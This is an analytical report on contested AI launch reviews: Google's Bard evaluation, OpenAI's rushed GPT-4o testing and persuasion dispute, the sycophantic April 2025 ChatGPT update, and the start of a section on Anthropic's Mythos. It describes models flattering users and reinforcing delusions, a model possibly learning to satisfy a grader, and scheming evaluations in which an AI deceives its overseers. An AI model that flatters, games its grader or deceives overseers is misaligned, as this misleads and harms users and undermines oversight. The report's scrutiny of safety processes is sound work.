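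By November 2023 Google had also loosened the limits on access and expanded Bard to 40 languages, but Doshi was still calling it "our experiment". Manyika and Hsiao (2023) used the phrase "an early experiment" in a version of *An overview of Bard* updated that October. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, had called the label "a PR trick" that let large companies reach millions of customers while avoiding accountability, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. Google had pushed Mitchell out in 2021, so she was not a neutral judge, but Google did keep using the label after Bard had grown beyond the small launch it was supposed to describe.

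Three documents would settle most of this. The edit history of the evaluation would show what Gennai removed, added and reworded. The version sent to the senior leaders, with any minutes of their discussion, would show whether they knew that the reviewers opposed the launch. A launch plan written before the evaluation would show whether Google had already chosen the waiting list, the two countries and the cap. If the plan included all three limits, the March review didn't produce them, but if Google added them afterwards, its account would be much more convincing.

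### Whether the newspapers had separate sources

The Times interviewed 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers. Both also saw internal documents. But both relied on unnamed people for their claims about the evaluation, and neither quoted its text.

The same people may have spoken to both the Times and Bloomberg. Few employees would have known how Gennai edited her team's evaluation, and the Times's two sources could have been the two reviewers themselves. Both outlets quote Mitchell and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher who had resigned from Google that year, so their reporters spoke to at least some of the same critics. Bloomberg published second and could have started from the Times's story. Its screenshots and its account of the December meeting are new, but they concern the quality of Bard and the pressure to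 release it, not what happened to the evaluation.

The two reports are therefore not independent confirmations that Gennai overrode her reviewers. Better corroboration comes from Gennai, who confirmed to both publications that she had changed or added to the evaluation. But she didn't confirm the claims most damaging to her, that she removed the recommendation and softened the description of the risks.

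### Later claims and Google's published rules

The allegation against Gennai resurfaced in 2024, after the image generator in Gemini, as Bard was by then called, produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an anonymous former high-level employee who repeated the allegation that Gennai had edited the evaluation and sent the product to leadership despite the evaluation's warnings. The former employee rejected her defence that a preview didn't need the usual review. They also claimed that some employees had wanted to examine Bard's training data after seeing worrying results, but were told "We got to get to market because we are losing to ChatGPT".

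This person may have been one of the original sources, so the article adds detail but can't be counted as a second confirmation. Google told Fox that these were "old claims that reflect a single former employee's view". That describes the original reporting poorly, since the Times had cited two people about the document's alteration.

One of the former employee's complaints supports Gennai's side. They said that Google assigned reviews through an online form with no reliable deadlines, and that many reviewers had no technical background and didn't understand the systems they assessed. If the two people who evaluated Bard were among those untrained reviewers, Gennai may have had errors to correct. The source has no information on whether they were. No one is known to have given sworn testimony about the Bard review, as Murati and Campbell did about OpenAI.

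The former employee also said Google had absorbed Gennai's team into compliance and trust-and-safety groups under Walker, the executive who had told the council to speed up. The former employee claimed that risk assessments then focused less on harm to users and more on risk to the business. Google says the reorganisation integrated its AI reviews into company-wide risk management. It also says it more than doubled the number of reviews in 2023, to over 500.

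Google has continued to publish accounts of how it manages these risks, including the *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which follows a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Google's update for 2023, the most relevant to Bard, describes "senior-management oversight" but doesn't identify the executives who approve a launch or explain what happens when reviewers object. In it, Google promises to release generative AI products only after they have incorporated "recommended or conditional mitigations", meaning changes that reduce a risk. Advice not to launch is not a mitigation, so Google could keep this promise and still launch a product its reviewers wanted to stop.

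## GPT-4o: the compressed testing before May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model accepts text, sound, images and video and can answer aloud. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it replies to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person in conversation. It matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and cost developers half as much.

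The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff squeezed the framework's tests into a single week to meet a date the company's leaders had already set. A more serious claim, made that autumn, was that GPT-4o had turned out after its release to be more persuasive than OpenAI's rules allowed. There is good evidence that the review was rushed, but much less that OpenAI released a dangerous model.

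### The days before the launch

The Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relies on three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Employees complained, but the testers still had only a week. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the launch.

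The "we" suggests this person took part in the review or worked closely with those who did. The remark is about how OpenAI ran the tests, not their results. According to the Post, the staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and many were unhappy because the company had treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

The party is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders would have ignored a bad result. The early invitation shows that the company expected to launch on time, but a company can plan a party for a product it is still prepared to postpone.

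The Post also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders resigned in February, before these tests, so he can speak about only earlier launches.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a fuller account in Fortune on 1 October 2024, in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*. They reported that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. One source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". The safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change.

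According to the sources, OpenAI scheduled its event for 13 May to draw attention away from Google's developer conference the next day. OpenAI knew that Google planned to introduce new AI features there and preview a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's.

The week in the Post's report and the nine days in Fortune's may be the same period. The launch was on a Monday, so nine days ending the night before would cover one working week and the weekends on either side.

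Kahn and colleagues write that multiple sources independently confirmed parts of the timeline first published by the Wall Street Journal. The sources, all anonymous, are current and former employees and people familiar with the company, and some may have spoken to the other newspapers too. The main point doesn't depend on them, because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team concedes it.

### OpenAI's reply

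The representative, who was also anonymous, told the Post that in April he realised the time for testing GPT-4o would be tight and spoke to company leaders, including Murati. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that his team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming.

A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing the tests so that it could start as soon as it received the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

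The representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests and denied that his team had skimped on them. But he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and was "just not the best way to do it". He said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future.

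Given these preparations, the single week of testing looks better than it does in the critics' account. By May the team had rehearsed its tests and lined up people to run them, so it could do far more in a week than a team that had not prepared.

The fallback plan also meant that a bad result could have changed which model the public received, even if it could not have changed the launch date. If the final model had been much better than the earlier version at helping to plan a biological attack, launching the earlier version would have avoided that danger. But the plan would not have helped if both versions had the ability, or if staff had found it only after 13 May.

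The plan is also strong evidence that the date was fixed. In April, while the team was still waiting for the final model, OpenAI's leaders had already agreed that if it failed they would launch something else, presumably on the same day. The warning to the SAG is also consistent with a fixed date, because there would have been almost no time to run another test if the group had wanted one.

### What had to fit into the week

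When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it said that no risk category had scored above "medium", but didn't give the score for each one. It published the details in the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The card dates some stages of the work but not the individual tests, so some of what happened in the final week has to be inferred.

OpenAI tested the final model under its Preparedness Framework in a week, but much of the testing came earlier. Outside red teamers began work in early March, about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI started with 10 people on early versions of the model, then gave 30 people versions with some safeguards, and later used groups of 65. In all, it worked with more than 100 red teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages. OpenAI also writes that it ran the framework's tests throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch".

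At the time, the framework covered four kinds of danger. For cybersecurity, staff gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. With ten attempts at each task, the model completed 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. For autonomy, they gave it tasks such as setting up another language model on a rented computer. It completed some of the steps but failed all 100 trials.

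The biological tests needed human participants. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that would not refuse. Tests of persuasion, the fourth category, also needed people, because staff had to measure how far the model's arguments changed participants' opinions.

Computers can run hacking tasks overnight, but a study with human participants takes time to organise, which is presumably why the team had booked evaluators in advance. The card doesn't specify which of these studies staff repeated on the final model and which they had finished on earlier versions. At a minimum, the week had to include the runs on the final model, a check of any surprising results, the SAG's analysis and a decision by the company's leaders.

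The compressed schedule seems to have affected the checking of test results most. According to Kahn and colleagues, the safety testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" by the launch, and the safety team had made only a preliminary judgement that the model was safe. The company's representative said there had been time to complete the tests. Both accounts could be roughly right if staff had run the tests but not finished reviewing the results. Dated test logs would show how much work remained on 13 May.

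The system card shows why such checks matter. In a few autonomy trials, the automatic grader recorded a pass, but staff who read through the trials found that the model had failed. For example, it had started a web server but ignored the instruction to make the server return answers from a language model. Without the check, GPT-4o would have looked more dangerous than it was. A hurried team could just as easily miss an error that made a model look safer than it was.

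### What OpenAI held back until later

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice on stage, but the version it released to the public in May could answer only in text. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI postponed the voice feature to the autumn because safety tests were continuing. Held cited the delay of some multimedia features as evidence that the company had been careful.

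The red teaming focused on speech and continued until late June. During testing, OpenAI found that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. Engineers trained the model to use only a few preset voices and built a classifier that cuts off the conversation if it detects any other voice from the model. They also trained it to refuse to identify people by their voices. Testing therefore led to changes before the public got the voice feature. OpenAI staged the release partly for safety reasons, though it may also have had technical reasons to wait.

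Two outside laboratories also tested GPT-4o, with reassuring results, but only after the text version was on the market, too late to affect the decision to launch it. METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own, gave the model 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity and did not find a significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for "scheming", in which an AI deceives or manipulates its overseers in pursuit of a goal, and judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

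At least one of OpenAI's studies probably finished after the launch too. To measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, staff surveyed more than 3,800 people about their political preferences and then asked them again a week later. OpenAI could not have run and analysed that study in a single week. It could have started earlier, but it had little reason to hurry because it wasn't releasing the voice feature yet. So the system card, published in August, probably contains results that OpenAI's leaders didn't have on 13 May.

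### The dispute over persuasion

According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that the model was insufficiently tested and too risky to deploy. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some time after the launch, a safety researcher discovered that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told coworkers that the model might be a "high" risk.

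OpenAI's published risk rating for GPT-4o was "medium". Its staff had tested whether articles written by the model, or conversations with chatbots based on it, changed participants' political opinions more than articles by professional writers did. Overall the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds staff had set in advance, this put the text version just inside "medium". The voice version was less persuasive than a human speaker and scored "low". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else.

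OpenAI could then deploy any model rated "medium" or below, so only a rating above "medium" would have barred GPT-4o from launching. The significance of a report that GPT-4o had exceeded "an internal standard" for persuasion therefore depends on which threshold the researcher had in mind. If it was the line between "low" and "medium", which OpenAI says the model crossed, the report would be consistent with the system card. If it was the line between "medium" and "high", OpenAI would have been selling a model that its own policy did not allow it to deploy, unless safeguards had brought the score back down.

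Fortune's source said GPT-4o had tested "high" for persuasion, and OpenAI's reply suggests that the source was right about the test results. The company told Kahn and colleagues that tests after the launch had produced higher ratings, but it blamed a flaw in the tests' methodology and said the ratings didn't reflect the model's actual risk. So a researcher could have obtained a result above the limit while the official rating was "medium" throughout. The press reports and the system card are both credible accounts of what people at OpenAI measured and concluded, and they conflict only over how persuasive GPT-4o was.

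The test could plausibly have been flawed. How persuasive a model seems depends on the topic, the participants, and whose writing it is compared with, and with only twelve comparisons, a few wins could be luck. OpenAI had also changed its method between the text study and the voice study, so the method was not settled, and the researcher's own claim was tentative.

On the other hand, OpenAI has not explained publicly what the flaw was, and accepting the result would have been very expensive, because OpenAI would have had to withdraw a model that millions of people were using or make it less persuasive. The system card's section on persuasion doesn't mention a higher result. The published accounts don't give a date for the result, so it may have come too late to include. If the researcher reported it before August, OpenAI should have included it and explained why it was rejected.

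OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, which gave it confidence in its assessment. This is weak evidence about persuasion in particular, because someone whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to notice or complain.

The researcher's analysis and any written response from OpenAI would show whether the flaw was real. Without them, the rating is best treated as disputed and the company's explanation as reasonable but unverified. Whether or not the flaw was real, another two or three weeks of review might have let staff find the high result, and perhaps any flaw in it, before the release.

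### Which charges hold up

Critics of the launch allege that the testers had too little time, that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date in advance, and that the company released an unsafe model.

The evidence that the testers had too little time is strong. The three people who spoke to the Post, the sources for the Fortune article and OpenAI's representative all describe a rushed process, though the representative had reason to play it down. They disagree about how much harm the rush did. The representative thought the tests were complete, while his critics thought the company had failed at the process. In this report's terms, OpenAI compressed the review but didn't skip it.

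The evidence that the date was fixed is at least as good, and it comes partly from OpenAI's side. The company told Kahn and colleagues that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with a plan, agreed in April, to launch an older version if the new one failed. The timing of Google's conference and Murati's reported refusal to move the date also suggest that it was fixed.

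The final GPT-4o model seems to have arrived only shortly before the launch, and because the date was fixed, the testers had less time. Most companies set a fixed launch date, and doing so can still leave plenty of time for testing.

There is much less evidence that OpenAI released an unsafe model. That charge rests mainly on one source's account of one researcher's provisional result, which OpenAI disputes. No one has described an adverse test result that executives knew about before 13 May and set aside. METR and Apollo Research found nothing alarming, although neither tested persuasion. GPT-4o's text abilities were also close to those of GPT-4 Turbo, which the public had been using for months.

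Later tests can't settle the question, because OpenAI had revised GPT-4o repeatedly by the time they were run. Anthropic evaluated GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models in the versions available to developers in June 2025, with some of the safety filters outside the models relaxed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes one earlier update, of 25 April 2025, that OpenAI withdrew after four days.

### The one-week claim in politics and in court

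A senator's letter or legal complaint that cites the Post for the claim about the single week adds no new firsthand account, though it can make the claim sound more official than it did in the newspaper. It becomes useful as evidence when OpenAI has to answer it. A letter might draw a written reply with dates, and a court can order a company to hand over test logs or can put a tester under oath. That evidence could show, for example, when the team received the final model and what the SAG read before giving its advice.

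The claim would have a further weakness in a lawsuit over a user's suicide, because the tests that week covered hacking, biological threats, political persuasion and autonomy. None measured how GPT-4o responds to a person in despair, or what happens to someone who talks to it every day for months. OpenAI would have learned no more about either by spending a month on the same tests.

The system card lists self-harm among the topics that OpenAI asked its red teamers to explore. OpenAI also writes that some users in early testing seemed to form a bond with the model, and it quotes one who wrote "This is our last day together." The company considered these cases harmless but said that it needed to study how such attachments develop over longer periods. A lawyer arguing that the safety review had missed something could start with that passage, because it shows that by August 2024 OpenAI had identified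 emotional reliance as a possible risk but had not yet measured it. The passage is not evidence that the model caused anyone's death, or that a later launch would have prevented one.

### Was GPT-4o an exception?

The representative's "Let's not do it again" implies that the GPT-4o review was unusual. Four months after that launch, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model designed to be better at reasoning tasks, and some of the same complaints came up.

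Kahn and colleagues report that Altman pushed for o1 to become a product almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, largely to impress investors in a new funding round. Many of the teams under Murati thought it wasn't ready, and some staff thought it wasn't safe enough. Executives overruled them, according to one source, and engineers were still doing retraining that would normally have come before the release. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sit on the board's safety committee, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations".

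The o1 case is harder to judge than the GPT-4o case. Kolter and Nakasone made their statement under their own names, but they didn't address whether staff had objected. The objections seem to have been partly about quality, and a model can be inconsistent and unfinished without being dangerous. OpenAI also released only a preview and a smaller version at first.

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025) provides the broadest evidence of a pattern. According to a summary on Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, and that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. One person testing OpenAI's models at the time, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in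 ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the new approach "reckless" and thought the company should be growing more cautious.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes the report's most quoted comparison, six months of testing for GPT-4 against a few days for o3, a successor to o1. The comparison exaggerates the change, because GPT-4's six months included product work, while the figure for o3 seems to be the time testers had with the model. GPT-4o had at least ten weeks of testing if product work is included, and about one week if only testers' time with the model is counted.

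A fairer measure would be the number of days between when testers received the final version and when the company decided to release it. GPT-4 might not do well on that measure either, because staff were still testing its release version four days before the launch. Still, eight people familiar with the process thought it had got worse, and they complained nine months after OpenAI had promised to allow more time.

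Automation is the best defence of the shorter schedule, though it doesn't speed up everything. If a computer can run in two days the tests that once took staff three weeks, a shorter review need not be weaker. Computers can run GPT-4o's hacking tasks quickly, and OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests as the first step. But people still had to read the autonomy trials that the grader had wrongly passed, and a study of whether novices can plan a biological attack still needs human participants. Automation also doesn't explain why the sources described less thorough tests and fewer resources, and they attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI could show that automation was the reason by publishing the tests it ran on an older model and a newer one, with the time each took.

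### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

In the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it promoted as better at coding and following instructions. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that OpenAI published no system card for the model, although it had published them for its earlier fine-tuned models.

OpenAI answered CyberScoop's questions by citing its policies. Its revised framework focuses on severe harms, and the company reviews an updated model if the model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. In 2023 OpenAI had also said it would prioritise testing for models more powerful than any already on the market. By implication, GPT-4.1 did not meet either condition.

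That may well be true. GPT-4o had scored "low" in three of the four categories, and a modest improvement on it would probably have stayed far from the thresholds. But without a system card, readers can't verify it. The missing card also doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the review. Staff could have tested GPT-4.1 without publishing the results, or the SAG could have decided that the framework didn't cover it. OpenAI's reply to CyberScoop doesn't rule out either possibility.

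SplxAI, a company that red-teams AI products, tested GPT-4.1. Its researchers had earlier built a financial adviser chatbot on GPT-4o, with instructions that included 11 security rules. They gave GPT-4.1 the same instructions and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

The result is useful, but the researchers had written the chatbot's instructions for the older model, and OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. The chatbot did better after they spent four to five hours writing new instructions based on OpenAI's advice. SplxAI also has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside testing. And a financial chatbot wandering off topic is much less serious than the severe harms in the Preparedness Framework. The finding is mostly a warning to businesses that might switch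 models without rewriting their instructions. OpenAI could have included that warning in a system card on launch day.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and that it was better to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped one. Fortune (2025) reports that he was still happy overall to see the framework updated.

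The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through investigations of influence campaigns and stricter licensing, according to CyberScoop. The framework therefore has no threshold that a new model would exceed by being as persuasive as GPT-4o allegedly was.

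## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that testers had doubted

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, which it had launched a year earlier after a compressed review. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The company then admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and that it had launched the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI itself published the evidence that it had set aside its reviewers' doubts, whereas in the earlier cases such evidence came mostly from insiders.

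### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2 May 2025). Users complained almost immediately, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), carried by Khaleej Times. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

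OpenAI writes that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

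That previous version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back any further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives this account some support, mentioning that the company also had to adjust the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. The March version had presumably passed much the same review, and the Times reports no objections to it from testers.

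The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; three of them died. The April update was public for only a few days, so if ChatGPT contributed to these crises, other versions were probably responsible for most of them. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's explanations, similarly argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing delusions for some time before the update made matters worse.

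### How users' ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI updates its models with reinforcement learning, scoring their answers on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed its memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when they tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

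Suppose, with invented numbers, that training scores each answer out of 10 for quality and for user approval. A user presents a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If quality makes up 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If quality's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

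Researchers had described sycophancy well before the update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) later derived that training increases sycophancy if agreeable answers are more common among a model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general.

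### What the review found

OpenAI says it ran several kinds of checks before launch. Staff used fixed sets of questions to test the model's personality and its ability in areas such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. They also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and sycophancy can harm users who mean no harm. In an A/B test, staff gave a small group of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

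None of the checks measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the launch process. According to the Times, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied on the same user approval that had distorted the training. A Stanford study published in Science in March 2026 shows that such approval can mislead. Its 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*.

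The only warning about the April update came from experienced model designers at OpenAI, who talk to each new version in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The update had good test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of these impressions alone. It launched the update and said a week later that this was "the wrong call".

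By OpenAI's own account, whoever made the decision knew of the testers' doubt and launched the update anyway. The company doesn't name that person. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but the Times doesn't say that he made the final decision. It is also unclear whether any tester advised against launching. The leaders set aside a doubt, which is less serious than overruling a formal recommendation.

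### A launch decision with invented numbers

A measured gain could outweigh an unmeasured doubt. Suppose a company tries a new version of its chatbot on 20,000 users, and 41% of them come back the next day, compared with 40% for the old version. Two of the company's five expert testers say the new version feels wrong but can't explain why. The manager values the extra returning users at 10 points. If the testers have noticed a real fault, it would do 60 points of harm.

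If she counts only what the company has measured, the launch is worth 10 points and she goes ahead. But if she thinks there is a 25% chance that the testers are right, its expected value is 10 − (0.25 × 60), or −5. She could also spend a week testing for the fault, which would take 1 point off the launch's value. If the test always finds a real fault, she has a 75% chance of launching a sound model, so testing first is worth (0.75 × 10) − 1, or 6.5. With these figures, testing first is better than launching immediately whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%.

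The favourable trial shouldn't reassure her much, because if the suspected fault is sycophancy, it might have helped the new version win. If a sycophantic version would win such a trial 90% of the time and a sound one 70%, the win raises the chance of a fault from 25% to 30%.

The best argument for launching immediately is that a company can quickly withdraw an update. If withdrawing it quickly limited the harm to 12 points, launching immediately would be worth 7 points at the original 25% chance of harm, slightly more than testing first. OpenAI did withdraw its update within days. But users hadn't agreed to the risk, and some harm is permanent, since someone who quit a job that weekend after encouragement from ChatGPT might not get it back.

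### What the Times added to OpenAI's account

Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. They report that engineers created many candidates for the April update and tested a handful with users. The most successful was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success.

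Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was off. One member told the Times HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. OpenAI describes leaders weighing a vague impression against good numbers, whereas the Times reports that testers had identified the fault, which OpenAI's own Model Spec told its models to avoid. The two accounts might still be compatible, because OpenAI limits its denial to the hands-on testing and acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Those discussions could include the Slack channel, which the Times mentions before it describes the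 launch but doesn't date. The channel's first messages would show whether the testers had named the problem before the launch.

OpenAI and the Times also give different orders for the checks. OpenAI lists the vibe checks before the A/B test, while the Times places Model Behavior's check after HH had won. If the Times is right, the testers had to argue against a version that was already the favourite.

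OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that the testers had doubts and that the company launched the update anyway. Its explanation for launching deserves less trust, because a company that admits a fault still chooses which causes to discuss. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and doesn't mention the testers. Willison (2025) found the first post "relatively thin" and thought the second resembled a good engineering report on a service failure.

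Even in the second post, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" only briefly, as one of the things an A/B test measures. It doesn't say that people returned more often with HH, or that this counted in HH's favour. A badly weighted reward signal is a less embarrassing explanation than a wish to keep people chatting, but both were probably involved. The Times, too, reports that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

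The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* also reports that managers overrode an internal team's warning, but it appears to be repeating the Times. State attorneys general may produce better corroboration. A coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general sued the company that October, alleging that it had concealed features that make ChatGPT especially sycophantic. The lawsuit could reveal the messages that testers and managers exchanged before the launch.

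### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if A/B tests looked good. Such a rule would have given the April testers' doubts much more weight. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

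There is good evidence that OpenAI now tests for sycophancy. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on its sycophancy test and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the test grades answers the same way, some of the improvement in test scores may come from the model learning to satisfy the grader. The A/B figures are more persuasive because they come from real conversations.

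Later that year, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added more tests, including one for emotional reliance. Transluce, an outside research lab, found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce possible delusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

It is much less clear that a bad result can stop a launch. The GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy doesn't give a score above which OpenAI would not have released the model, or say who could have blocked it. The most convincing evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back because its testers disliked how it behaved towards users. The company describes no such case there, though one could have happened without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its launch criteria, with a few examples of candidates that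 failed them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 "early-access partners". That feedback may have been useful, but partners trying a model on their own work differ from ordinary volunteers who use it for personal advice.

OpenAI has partly kept its promise about announcements. Its *Model Release Notes* include small style changes, such as one to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, of the kind it didn't announce in April 2025. But the entries for new models in its *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 describe features and availability without mentioning any known weaknesses in the models' behaviour. Flattery also remains a problem. On 29 October OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 that free users get, partly to reduce "excessively flattering language", as Tom's Guide reports in French.

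The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen", and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year, according to four employees who spoke to the Times.

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, but so many people protested that it quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. GPT-4o was the more sycophantic of the two, and OpenAI had said three months earlier that relying on what users liked was a mistake. Its promise to block launches didn't strictly apply, because GPT-4o had already been launched. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, officially because few people still used it. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street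 Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

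## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix security flaws in important software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. This model was of the same class and had strong safeguards. Three days later a US government order forced Fable 5 offline, and customers could not use it again until 1 July.

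In the earlier cases, critics mostly accused companies of rushing their reviews or playing down the findings, whereas critics of the Mythos decision accused Anthropic of exaggerating its findings. There is strong evidence that the model was unusually good at hacking. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have sold a harmless version to the public in April, because the model was also very expensive to run.

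### From internal testing to Project Glasswing

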